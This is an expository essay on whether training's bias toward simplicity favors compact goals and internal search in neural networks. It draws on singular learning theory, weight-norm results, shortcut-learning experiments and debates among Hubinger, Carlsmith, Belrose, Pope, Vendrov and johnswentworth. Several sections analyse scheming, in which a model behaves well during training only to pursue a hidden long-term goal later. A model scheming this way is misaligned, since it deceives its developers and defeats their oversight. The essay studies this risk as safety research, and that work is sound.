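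Volume can also favor useless functions. *Renormalized Entropy from Symmetries* (2026) analyzes a mathematical model of noisy training and finds that the settings that make a network output zero for every input can take up an overwhelming share of the volume. In one limit of the model, training ends at this zero function even when its loss is much higher than that of other functions, a result the paper calls "neural heat death". A preference for volume therefore helps only if the pressure to fit the data is strong enough to limit it.

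### When a simpler solution beats a more accurate one

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, describes how these two pressures trade off. It applies to Bayesian inference, which starts with a spread of probability over all parameter settings and shifts it toward the settings that predict the data well. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, use the theory to ask when training might settle on a simple but unwanted solution. Leaving out smaller terms, each solution has a score of

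$$n\,\ell + \lambda \log n,$$

and the solution with the lower score gets more of the probability. Here n is the number of training examples, ℓ is the solution's average loss, and log is the natural logarithm. The number λ, called the local learning coefficient, measures the solution's complexity.

The coefficient λ measures how fast the volume around a solution shrinks as the required accuracy rises. The volume of settings whose loss is within a small ε of the best is roughly proportional to ε raised to the power λ. For example, if the loss is w₁² + w₂², these settings form a disc with area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is w₁² alone, w₂ is free and the settings form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ is ½. A parameter that the loss constrains more weakly, as in w⁴, adds only ¼. With n examples, a setting becomes noticeably less probable once its average loss is more than about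 1/n above the best, so the remaining volume is roughly (1/n) to the power λ, whose negative logarithm is λ log n.

Suppose a simple solution has a loss 0.001 higher than a complex one, and a λ lower by 100. The higher loss costs it 0.001n, and the lower λ saves it 100 log n:

| Training examples (n) | Cost of higher loss | Saving from lower λ | Favored solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 921 | Simple |
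| 100,000 | 100 | 1,151 | Simple |
| 1,400,000 | 1,400 | 1,415 | Nearly even |
| 10,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,612 | Complex |

The simpler solution keeps its advantage until about 1.4 million examples, even though it is less accurate throughout. If both solutions had the same loss, the simpler one would keep its advantage regardless of the number of examples.

Premise 2 concerns that case of equal loss. But λ depends on how tightly a solution constrains the network's parameters, and a planner with short source code could constrain many of them. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues give an example in which the simpler solution is a heuristic. Human values may involve many special rules and exceptions, so a strategy that complies with them on most training inputs could take fewer effective parameters to learn than the values themselves. Simplicity bias would then favor that strategy over the intended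 objective.

They caution that gradient descent does not necessarily find the parameters that Bayesian inference makes most probable. There is some evidence that the two can behave alike. Carroll and colleagues trained transformers to solve regression problems from examples given in the input. As training continued, the models first approached a general solution, with a low estimated λ, and then moved to a memorizing solution, with a higher one. The theory predicts the same shift as the amount of data increases.

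### Small weights and short programs

Vendrov, who disputes premise 2, proposed in a reply to johnswentworth that large networks generalize because weight decay leads training to solutions with a small L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). He cited a grokking experiment in which weight decay slowly favored a general algorithm over memorization. Grokking is a sudden switch from memorizing to generalizing late in training. A solution with a small norm doesn't necessarily have a short description, so this account would explain generalization without supporting the compression argument.

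He also objected to the volume argument. If a good policy leaves most parameters free, engineers should be able to shrink a model such as GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100. According to Vendrov, they could shrink such models only by a factor of about two before performance fell dramatically, so most of the parameters seemed essential.

Lucius Bushnaq replied that a network with half its directions free would already have a very large volume of equivalent settings. He also doubted that free directions always correspond to individual parameters that someone could delete. For example, suppose a network multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and the correct overall factor is 6. Every pair of weights whose product is 6 works, so the equivalent settings form a curve, but setting either weight to zero breaks the network. Among these settings, weight decay would favor two weights of about 2.45,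 whose squares sum to 12, over the pair (6, 1), whose squares sum to 37.

Bushnaq thought that small norm and short description might be roughly equivalent. He had some mathematics suggesting that the volume around a solution is larger when the network computes fewer independent features and those features are smaller. He expected a penalty on the weights to limit how much information passes between parts of the network, and therefore to reduce the number of features. He hadn't formalized that last step and was unsure whether the resulting measure was Kolmogorov complexity. Vendrov answered that if small norm and short description really exert similar selection pressure, "that's definitely a crux for me".

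Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, has now proved a version of this equivalence. The theorem applies to networks that run the same layers repeatedly, like a program with a loop, and that store each weight as a multiple of a fixed step δ. For a function f, the smallest possible weight norm satisfies

$$\min \frac{\lVert\theta\rVert_p^p}{\delta^p} \sim \frac{K(f)}{\log_2 K(f)},$$

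where θ is the list of weights and K(f) is the description length. For p = 2, the left-hand side is the sum of the squared weights in units of δ². The symbol ∼ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows without limit.

Half of the proof turns a network into a program. Each nonzero weight is at least δ in size and adds at least 1 to the left-hand side, so a small norm limits how many nonzero weights a network can have. A program can reproduce the network by listing where those weights are. With 65,536 nonzero weights, each location takes about 16 bits, so the locations take about 1.05 million bits, and the values and other details add a smaller amount. In the other half, Musat turns a program into a network by storing the program in the pattern of zero and nonzero weights with almost no waste.

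The theorem supports Bushnaq's guess, but only for the network with the smallest possible norm, and training may stop well short of that. Musat also made a preliminary study of Bayesian updating from a standard prior over weights, which seems unlikely to match a preference for short programs. So weight decay could favor short descriptions at its optimum even if the volume argument is false.

The formula is also imprecise. For a description of 1.05 million bits, it gives about 52,000, a fifth less than the 65,536 weights in the rough count above. The two figures get close only for much longer programs. In the games example, the goal took 50 bits out of more than a million, so the theorem is far too coarse to show which of two policies of nearly equal length has the smaller norm.

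The kind of simplicity that training favors also depends on whether the network can loop. Musat describes a related result by Jacot for residual networks, which pass data through a fixed series of layers. In these networks, the smallest weight norm that can compute a function corresponds to the size of a circuit that computes it. A circuit needs separate parts for each step of a calculation, so a short program that runs for a long time can require a large circuit. A preference for small weights would then favor a planner that considers many options much less than it would in a network that can loop. This limit affects language models less when they write out intermediate steps, because they reuse the same weights for every word they produce.

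The L2 norm of a trained network's weights can be a poor guide to its simplicity. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, compared it with a measure based only on the network's outputs. They fit a polynomial to the outputs along a straight line between two inputs and calculate how much the higher powers contribute, so a network whose outputs change smoothly gets a low value. Across 27 training configurations of an image classifier, networks with lower values had smaller gaps between training and test accuracy. The L2 norm was related to the gap in the wrong direction, with larger weights going along with smaller gaps. This counts against reading simplicity directly from the size of the weights, though it doesn't show that weight decay is harmful, since the configurations differed in other respects.

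### Simple features and shortcuts

A simplicity bias can also lead a network to rely on a shortcut, a simple feature that predicts the labels in training but fails elsewhere. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built data sets to measure how strong this effect is. In one, each image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, always pairing a zero with a car and a one with a truck. Either half was enough to classify the image, though cars and trucks are much harder to tell apart than zeros and ones.

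Shah and colleagues tested which half of the images the networks used by shuffling each half among the images in turn. Shuffling the digits reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling the photographs made essentially no difference. The networks relied on the digits alone and didn't use the photographs, the harder clue, even as a backup.

They then made the simple feature less reliable. In an artificial data set with 50 features, one feature could separate the two classes with a single threshold, but with only 95% accuracy. Each of the other features allowed perfect accuracy but required several thresholds. The networks still relied exclusively on the simple feature. Neither combining several networks nor training on deliberately altered inputs solved the problem.

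The digit experiments by Marty and colleagues showed that the amount of training data determines when a network stops relying on a shortcut. Networks relied on color when they had little data, on shape, the useful feature, when they had more, and began to memorize watermarks when they had more still. Making color less reliable caused networks to stop using it with less data, and adding more watermark patterns increased the amount of data needed before networks memorized them. Marty and colleagues point out that limiting the training data can sometimes protect a robust solution.

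This complicates the idea that more training data will push a network toward one general solution. The move from color to shape fits that idea, since the network replaced a crude rule with one that works more widely. But the move from shape to watermarks replaced that rule with a long list of special cases, because the list predicted the training labels better. An agent trained on many games could do something similar if tricks specific to each game earn slightly more reward than a general method.

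### How the bias varies between networks

The choice of nonlinear function strongly affects the simplicity bias. Most networks use the ReLU or a close variant. The ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, let the data determine the function's shape instead. They described the function by its values at about 50 points, trained networks with it, and adjusted those values to improve performance on data held back from training.

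For image classification, the new activation functions were hardly better than the ReLU, and some resembled standard variants of it. But when the same networks had to output a digit's value as a number instead of choosing among ten categories, the new activation functions helped considerably, and the networks that used them learned more complex functions. The same was true for 16 tabular data sets. Ordinary networks often do worse on tables than decision trees, which are sets of if-then rules, because a small change in one column can completely change the correct answer. The new activation functions closed that gap. The usual simplicity bias is therefore partly a result of a design choice that suits images, and designers can weaken it for tasks that benefit from abrupt distinctions between cases.

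The optimizer, the procedure that turns slopes into parameter updates, also affects simplicity bias. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) studies Muon, a fast optimizer used to train DeepSeek-V4. In simple networks, ordinary gradient descent learns the strongest pattern in the data first and adds weaker ones later, so its solution grows in complexity step by step. Muon adjusts each update so that it learns all the patterns at the same rate, which removes this form of simplicity bias.

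One of their experiments comes close to the choice between a shared mechanism and many special cases. A network had seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output, connected through one middle layer. Each kind of input had its own code for the numbers 1 to 4, and the same rule linked numbers to outputs in every pairing of input and output. Training covered only 14 of the 49 pairings. Networks trained with ordinary gradient descent and with a simplified version of Muon both learned those 14 perfectly. The gradient descent network also got the other 35 right, so it had found the common rule. The simplified Muon network had memorized the 14 pairings separately and failed on the other 35.

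Muon isn't always worse than gradient descent, because learning the strongest pattern first helps only if that pattern is the right one. Dragutinović and colleagues trained networks on images of digits in which the position of a single bright pixel revealed the answer, then tested them on images without the pixel. When the pixel was faint, gradient descent relied more on the digit's shape and did better than Muon, but when it was bright, gradient descent concentrated on the pixel and did worse.

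Architecture also makes a difference. Paren compared transformers with simpler layered networks on parity rules, which depend on whether the number of 1s at certain positions in a string of bits is odd. Wrong labels hurt the transformers less than the simpler networks. But the transformers had difficulty learning rules over longer strings, even with a lot of data, while the simpler networks kept improving on them as the data increased. Paren attributes this to a stronger simplicity bias in transformers. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture, because the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and only they used weight decay.

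Parity rules can also be hard to learn despite having a short description. For a string of 20 bits, a rule needs only 20 bits to record which positions count, plus a line of code to add them up. But flipping any bit that counts reverses the answer, so a network that has found only some of the positions does no better than chance and gets almost no sign that it is making progress. The difficulty rises steeply with the length of the string. A planner with a short program could be hard to learn for the same reason, if Hubinger and colleagues are right that a search algorithm may help only once much of it is in place.

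## Whether simple weights mean a simple goal

The experiments on simplicity bias measured the simplicity of networks' functions and parameters, not of their goals. The argument for a compact objective therefore also requires that a network that is simple in one of these ways tends to have a simple goal.

### Four things that can be simple

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, finds discussions of simplicity in training "often problematically vague" about the kind of simplicity involved. He distinguishes parameter simplicity from the length of the code someone would need to rewrite a network's algorithm as an ordinary program. Two more kinds matter for the compact objective: the simplicity of the function a network computes, which Valle Pérez and colleagues measured, and the simplicity of a goal on its own.

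The two tic-tac-toe players described earlier, a stored table and a program that looks ahead, show how the four can differ. Suppose that they make the same move in every position:

| What is simple | What to measure | The table compared with the look-ahead player |
|---|---|---|
| Program | Length of code that follows the same steps | The look-ahead player is much shorter |
| Parameters | Number of parameters the solution ties down | Could go either way |
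| Function | Description length of the moves alone | No difference |
| Goal | Length of the goal's description | "Win, or at least draw" is short; the table has no goal |

The parameter comparison could go either way because looking ahead may take many separate parts in a network that can't loop.

A goal is also a small part of a large system. In the example of the agent with many games, the goal took 50 bits and everything else took 1,000,000. Trimming 1% from everything else would save 10,000 bits, or 200 times the length of the goal. So a bias toward short programs could favor a system with a longer goal, if that goal made the rest of the program slightly shorter.

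Carlsmith also doubts that the usual explanation for simplicity bias extends to goals. Simple functions tend to predict well because patterns in the world tend to be simple. But a goal doesn't predict anything, so unless there are objective moral facts, there is no true goal for a simple one to match. Training might still favor simple goals as a by-product of favoring simplicity elsewhere. He compares this to a person who thinks morality has no right answers but still prefers simple moral principles because simple theories work well in other areas.

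### A world model, a search procedure and a goal

The usual way to isolate the goal comes from a talk by Evan Hubinger, the lead author of "Risks from Learned Optimization". Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, treats a model as three pieces: a world model, a procedure for optimizing, and an objective for that procedure to pursue. The description length of the whole is then roughly

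$$K(\text{model}) \approx W + S + G,$$

where W, S and G are the lengths of the three pieces, as in the calculation with N games. If every candidate has to understand the same world and solve the same problems, W and S are the same for all of them. The candidates then differ only in G, and a bias toward simple models becomes a bias toward simple goals. Hubinger says that he doesn't necessarily expect real models to look like this, but he thinks the conclusions will generalize.

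Hubinger uses the formula to compare three kinds of model that all behave perfectly in training. The first contains a full description of the goal its developers intended. The second has a pointer, which picks out a concept the network already represents and makes it the goal. His example is a duckling, which has no inborn description of its mother and follows the first thing it sees. This takes much less information, but the duckling will follow the wrong thing if something else comes along first. The third has an unrelated long-term goal and behaves well in training only because that will help it reach the goal later, which AI safety researchers call scheming.

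Almost any long-term goal could motivate a model to scheme, so training could settle on whichever such goal has the shortest description. The other two kinds of model need longer descriptions as the intended goal gets more complicated. Hubinger concludes that the scheming model will be the simplest of the three if the intended goal is complicated enough.

All three models already have a goal and a search procedure, so the formula ranks goals but gives no reason to expect a model with a goal instead of a bag of heuristics. Carlsmith's analysis has the same limitation, since he assumes that the model pursues goals.

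Carlsmith also questions whether the three pieces separate so neatly. A model with an ulterior goal has to reason about why good behavior serves that goal and when to stop behaving well. This reasoning could take extra parameters, offsetting some of those saved by having a simple goal. When someone raised a similar point during the talk, Hubinger answered that such a model needs more computation but not a longer description, because it can work out what behavior training rewards from its world model as it runs, rather than storing that information. This answer is correct if the model's reasoning is already general enough to take the extra steps, but Carlsmith questions whether one reasoning procedure can serve any goal without modification.

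CoinRun is a simple example of a goal, G, that can't be separated from the world model, W. An agent whose goal is to get the coin has to recognize coins, while one whose goal is to reach the right-hand end doesn't, so changing the goal also changes what the world model must contain. Hubinger avoids this problem by assuming training so varied that every successful model has to represent everything relevant, including the intended goal. The less actual training meets that assumption, the less G can be considered separately from W.

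### The cost of pointing at a concept

Carlsmith begins with a rough upper limit on how much capacity a simple goal could save if the pieces do separate. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them for concepts about as complex as honesty, and knows at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes up at most about a million parameters, so a goal that didn't use the concept of honesty would save no more than a millionth of the model's capacity.

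Even this is too generous, because a capable model needs the concept of honesty to understand people, whatever its own goal is. The comparison should therefore count only the extra parameters needed to pursue honesty once the model has the concept. If the goal can point to the existing concept, it only has to add an instruction to pursue it. Carlsmith compares pleasure with wabi-sabi, a Japanese ideal of imperfect and impermanent beauty. Wabi-sabi may be the more complicated concept, but he sees no clear reason why a mind that already has both concepts would need more parameters to pursue it.

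Pointers could still differ in length if the model stored its concepts in something like a numbered database, with the simplest ones first. In Carlsmith's illustration, pleasure is number 15 and wabi-sabi is number 125,355. In binary, 15 has 4 digits and 125,355 has 17, so the pointer to wabi-sabi is 13 bits longer. He warns against relying on this picture, since it assumes that concepts simple to represent are also simple to point to.

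He thinks the argument works better if it rests only on how easily training can turn each concept into a goal. For example, the intended goal might rank 12,634th and reward 35,364th, while some goal that would motivate scheming ranks in the first 100. Pointing to that goal would take at least 7 fewer bits than pointing to the intended goal and at least 9 fewer than pointing to reward.

To estimate how large such differences could get, Carlsmith supposes that the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts that could become goals. Fifty bits are enough to give each concept its own number, so efficient pointers average at most 50 bits. If the intended goal has a pointer of about average length and each bit takes one parameter, a simpler goal saves at most 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model.

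The number of concepts hardly affects the result. Fifty bits are enough to number 2⁵⁰ concepts, over a thousand times as many as the model has parameters. For 500,000 concepts, about the number of words in an unabridged dictionary, 19 bits would be enough. The assumption about average length matters more, because an efficient code can give a rare concept a much longer number than the average. An intended goal that combines many concepts would also need many pointers and a rule for weighing them against one another.

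### What an extra bit costs

Whether 50 bits is a small difference depends on why training favors simplicity. One of two possibilities Carlsmith describes is that simplicity matters only because it helps a model earn reward, since a solution that uses fewer parameters leaves more for other purposes. He finds this the most compelling reason to expect training to favor simplicity. On this view, 50 spare parameters out of a trillion would barely improve performance, so a simpler goal would have almost no advantage.

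The other possibility is that training favors simple solutions even when they earn no extra reward. Carlsmith understands Hubinger to be imagining something like this, with simpler models proportionally more likely to come out of training. If each extra bit halves a model's probability, a 50-bit difference makes the simpler model 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, times as likely. The size of the rest of the model is then irrelevant, because two models that differ only in their goals have the same W and S, and the factor for those pieces cancels out of the ratio.

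The two estimates differ because they put a different price on each bit. Suppose that each extra bit halves a solution's probability c times over. A goal that is Δ bits shorter than another is then more likely by a factor of

$$2^{c\Delta}.$$

The results for the 19-bit and 50-bit differences are:

| Halvings per extra bit (c) | Advantage of a goal 19 bits shorter | Advantage of a goal 50 bits shorter |
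|---|---|---|
| 1 | 524,000 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| 0.5 | 724 | 34 million |
| 0.1 | 3.7 | 32 |
| 0.01 | 1.1 | 1.4 |

Mingard and colleagues found that in small, strongly biased networks, each extra bit of a function's complexity about halves the number of parameter settings that implement it, but extending that figure to the goals of a trillion-parameter model is a guess. The reduction could also be larger. If a pointer fixes one parameter for each bit and each parameter has 16 possible values, as in the earlier example of parameter simplicity, each bit divides the number of suitable settings by 16, and fifty bits divide it by 2²⁰⁰. So those 50 parameters can be a negligible share of a model's capacity and still greatly reduce the number of settings that implement its goal.

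In a comment on a later essay, Hubinger suggested that larger networks are more biased toward simplicity because they have room for algorithms that take more computation, so simplicity plays a larger part in which algorithm training finds. If he is right, the penalty on each extra bit of complexity may rise as models grow.

Training data can outweigh even a very large initial advantage. Carlsmith imagines 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every other goal, and supposes that each step of gradient descent can at least halve the set of remaining goals. A hundred extra steps would then overcome the difference, and a large training run might include more than a million steps. By the same reasoning, about 50 steps would offset a 50-bit difference between two goals.

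The comparison can also use loss. In the Bayesian theory behind the local learning coefficient, 50 bits is equivalent to about 35 units of total loss (50 times the natural logarithm of 2). If the simpler goal led to an average loss 0.001 higher, about 35,000 examples would cancel its advantage. But these comparisons only work if the goals produce different results in training. If two goals always earn the same reward, which is the case Premise 2 is about, more data will not favor either one, and the penalty per bit determines how much their lengths matter.

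Carlsmith points out that if training selected very strongly for simple goals and the order of learning didn't matter, a model could end up with whatever long-term goal is simplest, even one that never came up in training. For example, a model trained only to collect gold coins might acquire the goal "maximize hydrogen" if that were the simplest. He is skeptical of such predictions, and most accounts of how models acquire unwanted goals involve something closer to the training task. The CoinRun agents, for instance, went to where the coin had always been during training.

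One explanation would be that concepts that matter during training become easier to turn into goals. But this would also apply to the intended goal and to reward, since both matter a great deal during training. Carlsmith concludes that schemers probably can have simpler goals than other models, but that the difference may be quite small.

The case for a single goal would also be weaker if having one goal shortened the model only slightly. For example, a hundred pointers of 50 bits each would add only 5,000 bits to a million-bit model.

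### Whether there is a place for the goal

The estimates so far assume that a model stores its goal somewhere, and that changing what is stored there would make the rest of the model pursue a different goal. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject this assumption. They call it goal realism, the view that an AI has a real underlying goal that explains its behavior. They defend goal reductionism, which holds that an AI learns many heuristics for different contexts, and that people may describe its behavior as the pursuit of a goal. On this view, a short goal may accurately summarize what a bag of heuristics does without being stored anywhere in the network.

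One of Belrose and Pope's reasons is that keeping the goal in a separate place is inefficient. A system that could pursue any goal has to learn and keep information that is irrelevant to its current one, and it can't take shortcuts that work only for that goal. For example, a route-finder that only plans trips to Seattle could store the best turn at each junction, while one that accepts any destination has to keep a map and search it. They add that engineers generally get better results by training a whole network for a task than by assembling separately trained modules.

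johnswentworth objected that training a whole system together doesn't prevent it from developing separate parts, since evolution shaped organisms as wholes and they still ended up very modular. Varied tasks also make flexibility more useful. A route-finder that has to reach a thousand destinations may well need the map. But this only explains why a system would have a changeable place for subgoals, such as the next town on the route. Its overall goal could still be built into the machinery in a way that nothing else could easily replace.

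In the same discussion, johnswentworth wrote that he doubted, with low confidence, that general-purpose search inside a network produces a more compressed solution in current architectures. This is a concession, because his 2022 argument for search relied on compactness. He expects most of the risk from AI to come from future architectures that differ from current ones in important ways.

Belrose and Pope also argue that knowing a system's explicit internal objective may tell us little about what the system does. They imagine a hospital planner that asks a language model for N plans for an operation, scores each with a classifier trained to predict malpractice lawsuits, and picks the plan with the lowest score. With a moderate N, the planner's behavior depends on the plans the language model tends to suggest as well as on the scores. They expect that with a huge N, it would find plans that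 exploit flaws in the classifier, such as having the staff clean the operating room forever instead of operating. They think it would be unlikely to find creative schemes for avoiding lawsuits, because the classifier learned to recognize ordinary features of past plans.

"Minimize the odds of a lawsuit" is a short phrase, but the search minimizes the output of a trained classifier, which may have millions of parameters. A more powerful search makes the system's behavior follow the classifier more closely, including its errors. So a network can contain a search procedure and an explicit objective that isn't compact. A pointer to a concept has the same problem, since "go for honesty" means "go for whatever this network's concept of honesty responds to".

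Carlsmith replied in the comments on the essay that explicit goals help explain what people do. For example, he might buy a plane ticket because he wants to go to New York, and he represents both that goal and how the ticket would help him achieve it. He considers a model that plans this strategically to be goal-directed in a fairly strong sense. He agreed that scheming would be a much stranger hypothesis for models whose goals are only a convenient description of their behavior.

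Another commenter on the essay took a position in between. They were unsure whether people have anything like a separate place for goals, but thought that some changes to a person's brain would make that person coherently pursue something else. A network could also have a goal that is spread over many parts but that researchers could, in principle, alter. The goal's length would then be hard to separate from the length of everything else.

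### Counting goals and counting programs

Belrose and Pope's essay mainly criticizes counting arguments. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) describes these as inferring, from the fact that there are many more Xs than Ys, that an X is much more likely unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y. Here, the Xs are goals that would lead to scheming.

Belrose and Pope respond that the same reasoning would imply that networks never generalize. They describe a network trained on 992 of the 100 million possible addition problems with two numbers of up to four digits. Almost all functions that answer those 992 problems correctly get most of the others wrong, but the network generalized to new problems.

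Hubinger replied in the comments that the mistake is to count functions instead of programs. As in the earlier example of 20-bit programs, a short program leaves more bits free, so counting programs favors the simple rule for addition over a memorized list.

He then applied this method to goals, using the same division into world model, search and objective, which he again called unrealistic. Suppose the intended goal takes 40 bits to specify. Specifying that the model has some long-term goal takes 10 bits, and specifying which one takes another 40. Any particular long-term goal then takes 50 bits and is about a thousand times less likely than the intended one. But every string that starts with those 10 bits produces some long-term goal, whatever the remaining bits are, so long-term goals as a group are 2³⁰, or about a billion, times as likely as the intended goal.

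Steven Byrnes, in another comment on the essay, compared this to a program that begins with "the goal is" and takes whatever random bits come next in memory as the goal. The program's instructions are very short, but the resulting goal can be long and arbitrary. If scheming arises this way, it gives no reason to expect a compact objective. In the numerical example, training almost always produces a goal that takes longer to describe than the one the developers intended. Carlsmith similarly warns against confusing the simplicity of a set of goals with the simplicity of any goal in it.

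Belrose answered that she saw no reason to expect arguments about abstract computers to apply to neural networks. Hubinger agreed that real training has biases other than simplicity, but thought a preference for simplicity was a reasonable first approximation, since networks do generalize. Musat's theorem has since connected weights to program length for some networks, but it concerns the whole program and does not show how much of that program is a goal.

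### Why a short policy does not determine a goal

Belrose and Pope discuss an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A frog snaps at flies, and in its habitat the small black dots it sees are usually flies. It would snap the same way whether it was aiming at flies or at black dots, so its behavior there can't show which it is aiming at. Belrose and Pope conclude that goals never have perfectly precise contents.

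Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behavior leaves goals open to a much greater degree. They wanted to know whether an AI could work out what a person wants by watching what the person does, given that people make systematic mistakes. They represent the person as a reward function R, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy π:

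$$p(R) = \pi.$$

Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always returns that policy. So even perfect knowledge of a person's policy rules out no reward function.

Scientists usually deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't work here, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. For example, a person who always chooses tea over coffee could have any of these combinations:

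- A planner that always returns "choose tea" whatever the reward function is, and a reward of zero for everything.
- A planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and a reward of 1 for whatever the person in fact does and 0 for anything else.
- A planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and a reward of −1 for whatever the person in fact does and 0 for anything else.

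Each of these takes little more than a description of the policy itself. And no combination can be much shorter than the policy, since running the planner on the reward function is a short way to produce the policy. In symbols, every combination (p, R) that produces π satisfies

$$K(p, R) \ge K(\pi) - c_1,$$

while for the three absurd combinations

$$K(p, R) \le K(\pi) + c_2,$$

where c₁ and c₂ are the lengths of short conversion programs. If the policy takes 1,000,000 bits and each conversion takes 100, every combination takes at least 999,900 bits and the absurd ones at most 1,000,100. The correct explanation can therefore be at most 200 bits shorter than the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it will actually be longer, since an explanation that people would find reasonable has to describe the person's particular biases.

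Armstrong and Mindermann also show that any explanation of behavior has an opposite of about the same length. The policy stays the same if the reward function's sign is reversed and the planner pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives. So if someone chooses tea over coffee, the explanation that they prefer tea and act on that preference is about as simple as the explanation that they prefer coffee and always act against their preferences. They conclude that an AI would need assumptions about what counts as a mistake, which it couldn't get from observation alone.

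These results depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the correct explanation is written as the single digit 0 and all the others are extremely long. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language, roughly one in which the conversions are short, and they note that defining "reasonable" in general is a long-standing open problem.

The theorem affects any argument about trained networks that begins with the simplicity of a function. Even if a bias of the kind Valle Pérez and colleagues measured leads training to a policy with a short description, that policy can be divided into a planner and a reward in several almost equally simple ways, including one with no reward at all. The network may still have a goal. If the shortest program for the policy is a search for high scores, the planner that ignores its reward input contains that entire program,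 including the goal. The theorem shows that description length can't settle which part of the program is the goal.

Researchers can study a network by changing parts of it and seeing what happens, as well as by observing its policy. This would let them distinguish the two tic-tac-toe players, even though the players' policies are identical.

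## Whether search is worth its cost at run time

The stored tic-tac-toe table and the program that looks ahead make the same moves, but the program needs far more computation. To choose an opening move, a player with the table looks up one entry, while a program that searches every continuation plays out 255,168 games. Description length does not reflect this difference because it measures the bits in a program, not the steps the program takes, so two programs of the same length can have vastly different running times.

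In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, Vendrov argues that description length is a poor guide to what training produces, because a network has a fixed budget of steps and memory each time it runs and search uses up part of it. Search is therefore worth having only if a policy without it would make worse use of the same resources.

### Short programs that run slowly

Vendrov's example is bogosort, a program that shuffles a list at random until it is in order. It is probably about as short as a sorting program can be. But sorting n different items takes n! shuffles on average, which is 3.6 million for ten items and 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for twenty. At a billion shuffles a second, twenty items would take about 77 years. Merge sort, a standard method, needs a few more lines of code and sorts twenty items with fewer than 100 comparisons.

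Programmers often accept slow code because their own time costs more than the computer's. Vendrov suspects that this habit makes a short search with a simple objective look like the natural solution to a problem. He describes gradient descent, by contrast, as adjusting a computation with at most 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results.

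Those limits allow 5 billion operations. A chess network could use all of them to evaluate the current position. If each side has 30 legal moves, looking one move ahead for each player produces 900 positions and leaves about 5.6 million operations for each position. Looking two moves ahead for each player produces 810,000 positions and leaves about 6,200 operations for each. The network would search further ahead but evaluate each position much more crudely, and in many games a good evaluation of the current position could help more.

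Vendrov allows for exceptions, such as mazes that change at random. These have few regularities for heuristics to exploit, so little is lost by replacing heuristics with search, and a simplicity bias could be enough to favor it. He also limits his claim to search and doesn't rule out other goal-directed mechanisms, such as a controller that compares the current state with a target.

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, made related points to johnswentworth in the same month. He argued that outside small mazes, a system that searched with a fixed objective in every situation would constantly run out of time and repeat work it could have avoided by storing earlier results. He added that people, the one available example of general intelligence, don't search in every situation for the best way to achieve a simple objective.

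Turner also pointed out that an ordinary network has no loops within a forward pass, which is one run of an input through its layers. Ten rounds of search therefore need ten copies of the same machinery in successive layers, and gradient descent has to learn each copy separately.

This weakens the compression argument. Suppose that, for the agent with N games, 200,000 of the 1,000,000 bits of machinery are for one round of search and the rest are for the world model. Ten separate rounds raise the total to 2,800,000 bits and the break-even point from about 500 games to about 1,400. If every round also needs its own copy of the world model, the total is 10,000,000 bits and the break-even point is about 5,000 games. Turner acknowledged that the AI under discussion could carry information from one pass to the next, which would provide a loop.

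### Planning without listing every plan

johnswentworth replied that these objections assume an inefficient kind of search, in which a system lists complete plans and scores each one. A good planner can instead produce its own hints, as in the example of ignoring a maze's walls. He calls this method problem relaxation, and it can save a great deal of work.

For example, suppose a driver wants to go 50 blocks due east on a square grid of streets. With four directions at each junction, there are 4⁵⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible sequences of 50 one-block moves. A planner that works outward from the start, recording the shortest distance to each junction, avoids listing these sequences. But it searches in every direction, so it visits about 5,000 junctions before it reaches the destination.

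Relaxing the problem makes the planner more efficient. The planner estimates the distance still to drive from a junction as if no streets were closed, which is the number of blocks to the destination. It adds this number to the distance already driven and continues from a junction with the lowest total. A junction 10 blocks east of the start has a total of 10 + 40 = 50, while one 10 blocks west has a total of 10 + 60 = 70. If no streets are closed, the planner visits only the 51 junctions on the direct line. It visits more when streets are closed, but it still finds a shortest route. This algorithm, called A*, can use the same rule for any destination.

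Listing and testing candidates remains useful for small problems. johnswentworth thinks most of the work of solving a large problem is breaking it into small ones, where trying out possibilities takes little compute. The same planner can then handle each small problem.

The two sides also meant different things by search. Vendrov calls a process more search-like the more candidates it evaluates before choosing one. By that standard, a person who considers a few dozen options and otherwise relies on analogies does little searching. johnswentworth's definition doesn't depend on the number of candidates. He expected a general planner to use stored solutions and specialized hints as well. Those were the context-dependent computations Turner had in mind, so Turner asked whether they still disagreed. They still differed on how many planners to expect, and johnswentworth guessed that a trained system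 would have basically one.

In a reply to johnswentworth, Vendrov moved substantially away from his essay's position and toward expecting training to select something like A*, despite the extra computation. He called general methods for producing hints a strong argument for this. The point about reusing a planner on smaller problems seemed to him even stronger, but only for networks with loops, which excluded the transformers of the time. He still rejected the compactness argument because he doubted that training favors short descriptions.

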